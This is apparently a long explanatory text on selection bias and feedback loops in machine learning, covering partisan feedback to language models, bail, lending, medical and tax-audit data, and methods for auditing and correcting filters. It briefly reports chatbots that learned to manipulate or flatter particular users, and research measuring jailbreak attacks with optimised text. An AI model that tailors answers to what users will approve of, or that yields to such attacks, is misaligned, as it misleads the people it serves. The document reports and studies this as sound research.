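Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on 500 survey questions. One copy received feedback from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other received the reverse. They compared the copies on 160 new questions on which the two parties differ most. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' feedback gave answers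 that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

Several features of the experiment exaggerate the likely effect. Few real audiences are as lopsided as 90 to 10, and every simulated member of a party preferred whichever available answer was most popular in that party, so if 55% of Republicans favoured one of two answers, all the simulated Republicans chose it. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the copies of Mistral on only 3.8%. The experiment still shows that the make-up of a simulated audience can change a model's answers to questions it never trained on. Qwen's answers changed even in whole areas of policy that the researchers had left out of the training.

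As a remedy, they tested *pooling*, which replaces feedback from a model's own audience with feedback from the whole population. They used a very small Qwen model and ran each condition once.

| Share of feedback drawn from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies got feedback from the same population, though not from the same simulated individuals. The remaining 3.8% disagreement therefore roughly shows how much two copies differ by chance in this set-up. Most of the original disagreement came from the difference in audience.

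No one has observed the complete loop. Törnberg and colleagues modelled it with 5,000 simulated users and four models, each with a political position between −1 and 1. In every round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moves according to

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η(f − zₜ) − λzₜ.

Here z is the model's position, f is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly it responds to them, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back towards neutral. If the audience never changed, the model would settle at ηf/(η + λ). With the study's main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this is five-sixths of the way from neutral to f. But as a model moves to one side, it attracts more users from that side, which moves it further. Pooling gives every model the same f, so they all approach the same position.

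Small initial differences between models grew in the main simulation, but only when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. It set users' sensitivity near the top of the range that the researchers considered consistent with the companion experiment. Within that range, some plausible combinations made the models drift apart and others did not. The companion experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the kind of differences that feedback produces and switch models because of them, since it involved existing products, which differ in many other ways.

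Pooling is also easier within a company than between competitors, who have commercial reasons to keep their data to themselves and please their own customers. Pooling may also not be enough if the model's input identifies the user. In another test, the researchers gave each model a balanced mixture of feedback but labelled every user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave the two groups different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. The test had only one run per model, but Mistral's result resembles the therapy conversations, where a single model learned to treat users differently according to what each would approve of.

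## How can the bias be detected when the rejected data are missing?

Developers usually test a model on examples that they held back from training. If those examples passed the same filter as the training data, the test can't show what the filter distorted.

Suppose loan officers accept 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 630 of the 700 repay. Of the 300 they reject, 120 would have repaid. Model A, trained on the accepted applicants, predicts that everyone will repay. Model B is slightly less accurate on accepted applicants but correctly identifies many of the rejected applicants who would not have repaid.

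| Correct predictions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 700 accepted applicants | 630 (90%) | 616 (88%) |
| 300 rejected applicants | 120 (40%) | 225 (75%) |
| All 1,000 applicants | 750 (75%) | 841 (84%) |

The lender can calculate only the first row, so it would choose Model A. If Model A then replaced the loan officers, the lender would approve all 1,000 applicants, and defaults would rise from 70 to 250.

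The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail model had an AUC of 0.707 among released defendants, but they point out that this doesn't show whether the model would improve on judges' decisions. Even a weak model would help if judges released people at random, whereas a model with a very high AUC could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly.

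Methods for detecting the bias are strongest when they recover the missing cases, and weaker the more they have to assume about them.

### Sampling before the filter

An *audit sample* is a random sample of interactions that a developer sets aside before filtering and uses only to check the filter and the model. It includes interactions that the filter would have removed, in their true proportions.

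The sample can be fairly small if the bias is large. In the dialect example, the filter passed 95% of acceptable conversations in standard English and 75% of those in the dialect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations from each group. The bracket comes to 0.0475 + 0.1875 = 0.235 and the squared gap is 0.04, so n is about 47. If a fifth of acceptable conversations are in the dialect, a random sample of 235 will contain about 47 of them.

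Detecting smaller gaps, or gaps that affect rarer groups, takes far more data. Telling a pass rate of 95% from one of 92% requires about 1,060 conversations per group. If only 1% of conversations were in the dialect, a random sample would need about 4,700 conversations to include 47 of them. A developer can sample a small group more heavily, but only if they know to look for it. A random sample of 235 conversations has a 79% chance of including none from a group that produces one in a thousand.

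Different pass rates between topics don't necessarily mean a filter is faulty, and equal pass rates can hide a fault. Suppose a filter passes 80 of 100 conversations on each of two topics. On the first, 20 conversations are abusive, and the filter removes exactly those. On the second, 10 are abusive, and the filter removes 5 of those and 15 harmless ones. The pass rates match, but the filter removes 17% of the harmless conversations on the second topic and none on the first. It also keeps half the abusive conversations on the second topic.

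To find such errors, people who understand the languages and dialects involved have to judge the sampled conversations without seeing the filter's verdict. The filter's own classifier can't replace them, as the use of Perspective API for both filtering and grading showed. To reduce the human work, a different model can judge a large sample while people judge part of it. The developer should then estimate the model's error rate separately for each group, since the model may misread the same dialect as the filter.

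An audit sample works best when the filter removes finished records. It can't include people who have stopped using the service. A lender can sample rejected applications, but it won't know who would have repaid unless it lends to some of them, which is a form of exploration.

Some organisations make the gap harder to see by recording a missing outcome as a negative one. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with sepsis. Doctors test 80 of the 100 in the first group and 50 in the second, and the hospital records everyone untested as healthy. The records show sepsis rates of 8% and 5%, and a model that underestimates the second group's risk will appear accurate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies this problem, known as *disparate censorship*. A hospital can look for it by comparing how often doctors test patients with similar symptoms in each group,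 although its records may not include every symptom the doctors saw.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, the lenient ones reveal outcomes that the strict ones would have hidden. *The Selective Labels Problem* used this to develop a method called *contraction*. Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to New York's bail judges, whom they divided into five groups by leniency. For every 1,000 defendants, it works as follows:

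1. Take the most lenient judges. They released 829 defendants, whose outcomes are in the records.
2. Use the model to rank these 829 by predicted risk.
3. Choose a stricter group for comparison. The second most lenient judges released 763.
4. Remove the 66 riskiest defendants from the list of 829, as if the model had advised jailing them.
5. Count the missed court appearances among the remaining 763, and compare them with those among the 763 whom the stricter judges released.

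The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed appearances than the most lenient ones. Jailing the extra defendants in the model's order of risk would have cut missed appearances by 20.1% with the same number in jail. All of those extra jailings would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the stricter judges' extra jailings.

This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the model selects people to jail only from those a judge released. It also requires both groups of judges to hear similar cases. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

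The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information that isn't in the file. If lenient judges noticed gang tattoos and strict ones didn't, the defendants released by lenient judges would be unusually safe, and the judges' skill would make the model look better than it is. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by the others. If the lenient judges had such a skill, the model's risk predictions would have been too low, but on average they matched the actual outcomes.

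Contraction can test only policies stricter than those of the most lenient judges. Even the most lenient group of judges jailed 171 of every 1,000 defendants, and the method provides no evidence about what those people would have done if released. It can therefore show that judges release risky defendants, but not that all judges wrongly jail a certain kind of low-risk defendant.

When the outcomes of rejected cases are missing, researchers can sometimes calculate a range. Suppose a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court. If the judge had released all 100, between 12 and 29 would have missed court. If a stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 60 defendants, 7 of whom miss court, the range is much wider, from 7 to 47. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient decision-maker provides the most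 informative lower limit. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) shows how to add an assumption about how often two judges would disagree about the same defendant. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting range may exclude the true number.

### Asking experts about the missing cases

Contraction uses disagreement between decision-makers. Where decision-makers all agree, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating that as evidence. In their study of the child-maltreatment hotline, they trained a second model to predict which referrals call workers would investigate. When the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%, they assumed that the workers were right to dismiss the referral and added it to the test data as a case without harm.

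This made little difference to the results on the real data, where few dismissals were that predictable. In the altered data, where confident dismissals were correct by design, it showed that the model trained only on investigated referrals performed very poorly when it flagged just its highest-scoring cases. Testing on the investigated referrals alone did not reveal this problem.

Usually only one worker handles each call, so the records don't directly show whether others would have agreed. A confident prediction might reflect the habits of one night-shift worker who handles a kind of call that nobody else sees. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They treated a prediction as evidence of agreement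 only if it was confident and didn't depend heavily on one or a few workers.

Experts may also agree because they share a mistake. If every call worker assumes that reports about wealthy families are exaggerated, the method will count those children as safe, and a model that has learned the same assumption will pass the test. The researchers acknowledge that the recorded data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the experts' decisions fall equally on different demographic groups, but neither result would prove whether the decisions are biased.

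Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. In the cardiac-arrest study, three to five experts reviewed each patient whose potential for recovery was unknown and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared models that gave these estimates different weights in training.

| Weight on experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
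|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, so the AUC alone would not show how they differed. But the first model gave patients with unknown outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The patients in its training data had generally arrived in better condition, and more than two-thirds of them recovered.

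The strongly weighted model isn't the best of the three just because it agrees most with the experts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better, and answering 50% for everyone would score 0.25. This model scored 0.407 because it gave low chances even to patients who recovered. (It also trained with a much heavier weight on known poor outcomes, so the experts' estimates were not the only cause.)

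The experts' estimates are guesses too. If experts share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, a model trained to match their estimates will inherit it. The large gap is a reason to scrutinize the first model's predictions for these patients, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have recovered.

### Training with and without the filter

A developer can measure a filter's effect on a language model by training one version with the filter and one without it, keeping everything else the same. Filtering also makes the training set smaller, so a good comparison includes a third version trained with the same amount of data removed at random.

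In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for safety filters. They started with Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning chatbots, and removed 20% of it in different ways. One filter was a language model that scored each example's content for safety. Another, which they designed, removed examples whose effect on a model resembled that of training on unsafe answers. They then attacked the trained models with harmful requests, adding text optimised to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack worked, averaged over three training runs.

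| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Content filter | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Researchers' filter | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

For the largest model, the researchers' filter lowered the attack's success rate by 4.7 percentage points, but removing examples at random lowered it by 2 points, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the improvement. For the three smaller models, random removal didn't help noticeably, so the choice of examples accounts for the improvement.

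Repeated runs also matter. Qwen's average score on school mathematics problems after unfiltered training was 52.6%, with a standard error of 8.2 points, so comparing one filtered and one unfiltered run could have shown a large gain or loss by chance.

Paired training reveals only differences that the tests measure. These tests covered attacks, refusals and general skills, but did not compare dialects or languages. Welbl and colleagues measured different groups separately in their paired runs on filtered web text, and found losses that an overall average would have hidden. Tests should also vary the user, since public benchmarks failed to detect a chatbot that had learned to manipulate only certain people. For example, a tester could ask the same question about gambling as a user who seems independent and as one who seems to rely on the chatbot for approval.

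Cost usually limits paired training to small models, and the result may not hold for large ones. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, filtering helped the smallest model, but the larger ones eventually did better without it.

### Following shares and variety over time

To tell whether a bias is growing, a developer has to record each group's share of interactions before and after filtering in every round, not just once. In the dialect example, the dialect's share of incoming conversations stays at 20% if the filter has no effect on traffic, but falls every round if the loop is closed. A falling incoming share therefore shows that the mix of users is changing as well.

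If dialect speakers make up a smaller share of a chatbot's users after retraining, they might be leaving because the chatbot serves them worse, or an advertising campaign might have brought in other users. The developer can separate these explanations by randomly assigning some users to an unchanged model. If dialect speakers leave the retrained model faster than the unchanged one, retraining is probably the cause.

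The developer also needs to record how varied each version's answers are. To do this, the developer can give every version the same prompts, generate perhaps 100 answers to each, and count how many different solutions or storylines appear. The settings that control randomness must stay the same, because lowering them makes answers more alike without any retraining. The test won't reveal a loss of variety on subjects that the prompts leave out.

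### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

A developer may want to know which training examples caused a model's bad behavior. Training on an example changes the model's parameters in a direction set by the *gradient*, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. If the gradients of an example and an unwanted answer point in similar directions, training on the example makes that answer more likely. Reddy and colleagues compressed these gradients and calculated them only for the last four blocks of a model's layers, which let them process the whole Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs.

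The researchers first tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model, then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The method can find a real connection that isn't visible in the text, but for Qwen it would be a poor guide to whether any one example was responsible.

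The researchers then used the method as a filter, scoring Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe answers and removing the highest-scoring fifth. The removal rates show why such a filter needs its own audit. It removed 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that try to provoke harmful answers, and some of the removed examples were plain refusals. It also removed 7.9% of one mathematics collection and 19.4% of another, while the content filter removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each.

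The filter also removed some languages more than others. In WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, it appears to have removed about 27% of the English conversations and 5% to 12% of those in each of the other major languages. These percentages come from multiplying the researchers' ratios, 1.46 for English and 0.26 to 0.65 for the other major languages, by WildChat's overall removal rate of 18.7%. The researchers describe 1.46 as the English rate relative to other languages, but their stated method compares it with the overall rate, which also fits better with the other ratios. In Aya, a multilingual collection in which only 6.7% of examples are in English, English was again the language the filter removed most.

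This is clear evidence that pass rates were unequal, but not that the filter made a mistake. English conversations may have contained more of the short, compliant replies that the filter tended to remove. The unsafe answers used for comparison were also in English, which could have raised the scores of other English text. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may explain the result. They didn't measure whether the filtered models served English speakers worse.

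Tracing starts from examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it can't find a problem that nobody has noticed. Reddy and colleagues did not test it on sycophancy or other specific behaviours, and they found that scores based on one model's answers don't always carry over to another model. Tracing also examines only the examples it is given. If a chatbot answers dialect speakers badly because a filter removed their conversations, none of the remaining examples caused the problem. A developer who kept the removed conversations could compare the gradients of those conversations with those of good answers to dialect speakers, to see which conversations would have helped.

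## How can the bias be corrected?

A developer who knows how often a filter passes each kind of record can correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds it passes less often. If the filter kept no records of some kind, the developer has to either make an assumption about the rejected ones or accept some of them.

### Giving scarce records more weight

Filtering multiplies the share of each kind of interaction by its pass rate and divides it by the overall pass rate. Reversing the two steps recovers the original mix:

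p(x, y) = p(x, y | S=1) · P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y).

P(S=1) is the same for every record, so the developer only needs to weight each kept record by 1 divided by its propensity. Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*. In the dialect example, 760 standard conversations and 150 dialect ones passed the filter. Weighting them gives 760/0.95 = 800 and 150/0.75 = 200, the original numbers. A chatbot that can learn only one reply length then learns 92 words, as it would have without the filter. That is still 32 words longer than dialect speakers want, because weighting removes the filter's effect but the average still mostly reflects the majority. Weighting also can't account for dialect speakers who have already left, since they produce no conversations to weight.

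An audit sample can supply the pass rates. The filter in the earlier example, which favours satisfied users, keeps 60% of all conversations, and users are satisfied in 75% of those. If an audit sample shows that users are satisfied in 50% of all conversations, the pass rate must be 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% for satisfied conversations and 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 30% for the others.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate things they like. They used a model to fill in the missing film ratings in MovieLens data, which gave them a "true" rating for every user and film. They revealed about 5% of these ratings, with a four-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating. They then compared a set of predictions that gave five stars to some one-star films with another that gave five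 stars to the same number of four-star films.

| Films wrongly given five stars | True average error | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the much worse predictions looked better, because the revealed ratings included few of the films they got wrong.

Weighting also improved training on real ratings. On a Yahoo dataset of songs that users had chosen to rate, it reduced the squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On online shoppers' ratings of coats, it reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093. The researchers estimated propensities for the songs with the help of about 2,700 ratings of random songs, but had to infer those for the coats from the characteristics of the shoppers and the coats. The random ratings may explain part of the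 larger improvement on songs, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

Low pass rates make weighting unreliable. If a filter keeps 1% of some kind of conversation, each survivor gets a weight of 100. Of 500 such conversations, five survive on average, but three or eight could easily survive by chance, and the developer would then estimate 300 or 800. A single mislabelled survivor also counts as 100 mistakes. Capping the weights at 20 makes the estimate steadier, but this kind of conversation then counts for only a fifth of its true share. Schnabel and colleagues show that such a compromise can be worthwhile if the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. If the pass rate is zero, the method can't help because there are no survivors to weight.

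*Doubly robust estimation* combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For each case, it replaces the outcome with

μ(x) + (S / π(x)) · (y − μ(x)),

where μ(x) is the predicted outcome, π(x) is the estimated propensity, and S is 1 for a kept case and 0 for a rejected one. A rejected case simply gets the prediction. A kept case gets the prediction plus its weighted error, which also makes up for the errors on similar cases that are missing. If selection depends only on x, the average error over many such cases is

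(μ(x) − m(x)) · (1 − P(S=1 | x) / π(x)),

where m(x) is the true average outcome. If either the prediction or the propensity is right, one of the factors is zero and so is the error. If both are somewhat wrong, the errors multiply. For example, if the prediction is 10 percentage points too high and the true propensity is 80% of the estimate, the remaining error is only 2 points. The method still requires overlap, so it can't repair a pass rate of zero either.

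Adding fresh original data and pooling feedback from different audiences, both described earlier, work without propensities but need data that the filter has not distorted.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of applicants they turned down, a practice they call *reject inference*. In a simple version, *self-learning*, a model trained on accepted applicants labels some of the rejected ones, and the lender then retrains it on both groups.

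Labels that a model assigns to rejected cases can repeat the bias they are meant to correct. The lender in the earlier example thinks that 70% of seasonal workers repay, when the true figure is 90%, and lends to none of them. If it uses its own model to label 100 rejected seasonal workers, it will record about 70 repayments and 30 defaults. The retrained model will again estimate 70%, and the lender may become more confident in this mistake because 100 more records appear to support it, although none of them comes from an actual loan.

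An older method, augmentation, gives accepted applicants more weight if they resemble rejected ones. The method assumes, as *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, that an applicant's chance of defaulting does not depend on whether the lender accepted them. This assumption can fail when staff overrule the model. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the example of applicants with a county court judgment against them, whom staff may reject even when the model would accept them. If the training data leave out the judgment, these applicants will look as safe as accepted ones with otherwise similar files, and augmentation would underestimate their risk. Self-learning had the opposite problem with the seasonal workers, whose risk it overestimated.

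Some lenders can buy credit bureau records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Unlike guesses about how those applicants would have repaid, these records are new evidence. But they exist only for people whom another lender accepted, so they are filtered too.

Reject inference can still be useful because the lender knows the rejected applicants' features. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi (2019) used different training procedures to label the rejected applicants and to build the final model. This worked better than ordinary self-learning and earlier methods on a real credit dataset. The study also introduced a way to compare methods without treating guessed labels as true outcomes. But removing all the bias may not be the best goal, since *Fighting Sampling Bias* reports a trade-off between reducing sampling bias and keeping a credit model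 accurate.

### Learning from disagreements between decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers, which the bail study used to test a model, can also supply some of the missing outcomes for training. Suppose a bank randomly assigns similar applicants to two loan officers. For every 100 applicants, the strict officer accepts 40, of whom 31 repay, and the lenient one accepts 80, of whom 59 repay. The lenient officer's 40 extra loans therefore produce 28 extra repayments, a rate of 70%.

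If those extra borrowers are a fair sample of all applicants, 70 of every 100 applicants would repay. The lenient officer's records show 59 repayments, so 11 of the 20 applicants whom that officer rejected would have repaid, even though nobody lent to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives the general formula for any number of decision-makers Z, where D is 1 for an accepted case and Y is 1 for a repaid loan:

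P(Y=1 | x) = Cov(D·Y, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x).

With two officers, this is the extra repayments divided by the extra loans.

Random assignment alone doesn't guarantee that the formula is correct. It is correct if, in addition, all the officers respond to unrecorded information in the same way, so that a more lenient officer raises every applicant's chance of acceptance by the same number of percentage points. Real officers may not behave like this. A lenient officer might first add the safest applicants that the strict officer rejected. The extra borrowers would then be riskier than the first 40 but safer than the 20 still rejected, and their repayment rate might not match the average.

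According to the study, such conditions are often implausible. It offers a more cautious method based on ranges like those calculated earlier for judges. The lenient officer's records alone give a range of 59% to 79%. The method trains a classifier to limit its worst possible error given such ranges. If the whole range is above 50%, the classifier learns to predict repayment. If the range runs from 30% to 80%, it still leans towards repayment, but the example gets less weight.

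The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 home loans whose outcomes they knew. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on information hidden from the classifiers, then deleted the outcomes of the loans these officers rejected. Inverse propensity weighting did about as well as ignoring the problem, because its weights depended only on recorded features. Both new versions did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden information mattered more. The cautious version did better than the exact one even when the conditions for the exact formula held, perhaps because the ratio in that formula is hard to estimate.

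### Accepting some predicted rejections

If everyone rejects a case, comparing past decisions cannot show how it would have turned out. *Exploration* means accepting some of these cases anyway to find out.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why a lender that always accepts applicants above a cutoff and rejects the rest may never find the best cutoff. If the lender starts out so strict that everyone it accepts repays, a learning method that changes the cutoff only in response to mistakes has none to correct, so it never becomes more lenient. The paper proves that such a method can't reach the best cutoff from one that is too strict, however many times the lender retrains.

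A model that extrapolates can sometimes overcome this problem. In a simulation based on US credit scores, a new bank needed 70% of its loans to be repaid. It lent to everyone above an initial cutoff, fitted a logistic regression to the results, and used the model for later decisions. Those decisions were close to the best possible when the initial cutoff was lenient, but essentially useless when it was 650 or more on a scale from 300 to 820. The bank started with 10,000 applicants, and more data would not have helped.

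The problem disappears if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance and the lender records that chance. For example, a lender might accept everyone it expects to repay and a random 5% of its predicted rejections, then give each loan in that 5% a weight of 20 in the next round of training. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that data collected this way are enough to find the best policy. A fixed rule, such as accepting every twentieth predicted rejection, could serve the same purpose as random selection.

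Exploration costs money when the model is right. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. If it lends to 100 seasonal workers and 70% repay, as it expects, it loses 50 units. If 90% repay, it gains 50 units and can expect the same gain from every further 100 workers.

How long a lender should explore depends on how much it values future profits, as Wei showed for a single type of applicant. Suppose the lender considers every repayment rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. It then expects to lose 1.5 units on its first loan. If that loan revealed the exact rate, the lender could expect to earn 0.1 units from each later applicant by lending only if the rate was above 80%. These profits are worth 9.9 units in total if each successive applicant's profit counts for 1% less than the last, but only 1.9 if it counts for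 5% less. In practice, learning the rate takes many loans, so a patient lender has good reason to start exploring, but an impatient one may not.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used exploration on a large scale, auditing about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS also uses these audits to train a model that selects other returns for targeted audits. It doesn't train the model on the results of the targeted audits, so the model's selections don't affect its later training data.

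Random tax audits recover less money than targeted ones and burden more people who owe nothing. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate underpayment across the population. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated choosing 600 returns a year. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, groups returns by predicted underpayment and chooses more often from the higher-risk groups, but gives every return a known chance of selection. Inverse propensity weighting then uses those chances to correct the population estimate for the uneven selection.

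| How the returns were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated underpayment | Variation between runs | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

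Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions did not reduce the money recovered, as a harmful feedback loop might have. The researchers suggest that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns caused it to explore by accident. However, the model's estimate of total underpayment was substantially biased.

Adaptive bin sampling removed almost all of that bias, but its estimates varied a lot. Its typical error in a single run, counting both bias and variation, was about 31%, compared with 19% for choosing the highest predictions and 10% for adding some random audits. The IRS prioritizes unbiased estimates. Random errors tend to cancel when an agency averages many estimates, but a consistent bias remains.

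### Who bears the cost of exploration?

Exploratory tax audits burden the people selected, who may have done nothing wrong, while the benefits go to the government and other taxpayers. At 600 audits a year, random selection would put about 319 people through an audit that changed little or nothing, compared with about 226 under adaptive bin sampling.

In lending, the applicants selected for exploration receive loans. The lender risks its money, and a borrower who defaults may end up with a damaged credit record. Exploring close to the cutoff limits both risks. With the same profits and losses as before, a loan to someone with a 78% chance of repaying loses an average of 0.1 units, while a loan to someone with a 40% chance loses 2. A lender can start near the cutoff and move further down only if the results are good. However, it will learn little about the applicants it considers riskiest,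 who may include a group whose chance of repaying its model badly underestimates.

In bail decisions, randomly releasing some defendants who seem dangerous is harder to justify. It would benefit those defendants, but much of the risk of crime would fall on people who have no say in the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomisation unethical here, since it would mean deciding releases by coin flip. Courts already produce some of the same information when they assign similar cases to lenient and strict judges.

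In medicine, the harm from randomizing depends on the decision. A hospital could learn which sepsis cases doctors miss by testing a few randomly chosen patients whom they would not have tested, and those patients would only have to give a blood sample. Withdrawing life support at random would be indefensible. Continuing it for some patients when doctors would otherwise have withdrawn it could show whether those patients would recover, but it might also prolong suffering for them and their families.

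Random decisions may treat two people with identical files differently, even when the average cost is low. Wei's policy for impatient lenders avoids random decisions, but it treats early applicants more leniently than later ones, which he calls "sequence unfairness". When a filter removes finished chatbot conversations, auditing a sample of them avoids these problems for users, though reviewers may have to read abusive material.

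### Training for the worst case

Some developers decide against exploration. Gmail's search bar can show files from Google Drive, but an early rule turned this feature off for people who seemed unlikely to use it, so Google never learned whether they would have clicked. In *Training Machine Learning Models With Causal Logic*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) judged it impractical to run experiments that switched the feature on and off, because this would confuse users.

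The researchers instead calculated a minimum for the chance that someone who had not clicked would have done so if shown the files. It equals the share of people who click when shown the files, minus the share who use Drive at all. If these shares were 30% and 20%, the minimum would be 10%. The researchers used this minimum to identify a group of promising users and rewarded the model for showing files to them. In a week-long live test, the new model's click rate was 9.15% higher than the existing model's, with no significant increase in computing costs. The minimum is valid only if the first share comes from a fair sample of users, which a rule based on past activity would not provide. The higher click rate does not show that the minimum was accurate.

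Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds more directly in their robust retraining method. For accepted applicants, the lender trains on the actual outcomes. For each rejected applicant, it assumes only that the chance of repayment, a, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The expected loss is

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + a · (ℓ(x, 1; θ) − ℓ(x, 0; θ)),

where 0 means default and 1 means repayment. This is a straight line in a, so the worst case is always at l or u. The method uses a smooth function slightly above the worse of the two values and chooses the model with the lowest total loss.

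In the earlier example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepted only the 10% with x = 1. Training on full data would give θ = 0, while retraining on accepted applicants drove θ to its maximum of 5. If the lender assumes nothing about the rejected applicants (l = 0 and u = 1), robust retraining gives θ ≈ 0.11. The model becomes much less overconfident, and its average loss over the whole population falls from about 4.5 to 0.74. But robust retraining doesn't reveal that the rejected applicants would repay. The model gives them a 47% chance of repaying, just below the 50% cutoff, so the lender still turns away 90% of applicants.

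Valdrighi and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. Let κ be the largest distance, in any round, between the model that robust retraining chooses and the one that full data would have produced. For logistic regression,

κ ≤ (R / γ) · (share rejected) · (average width of u − l among the rejected),

taking the worst case over the models the lender might deploy. R is the maximum size of an applicant's list of features, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, as before. If η = εβ/γ is below 1, so that retraining on full data would converge, the model eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable point. For example, if the lender rejects 40% of applicants, R/γ is 10 and η is 0.5, the limit is 8 when the lender knows nothing about the rejected applicants. It falls to 0.8 when the average width is 0.1.

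The lender can narrow the ranges by comparing rejected applicants with similar accepted ones. Suppose the chance of repayment can't change by more than 5 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If an accepted applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, a rejected applicant two units away must have a chance between 70% and 90%. The lender needs expert knowledge or some random acceptances to set this limit, because records of accepted applicants alone can't show how quickly the chance of repayment changes among the rejected.

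The researchers tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, based on US credit scores. Each decision affected applicants' later scores. After 400 rounds, robust retraining ended 0.212 from the stable point, closer than any alternative without access to the missing outcomes. This run used the correct limit on how quickly repayment changed. When the researchers instead estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, the distance rose to 0.363, but the loss increased by only 0.001, from 0.336.

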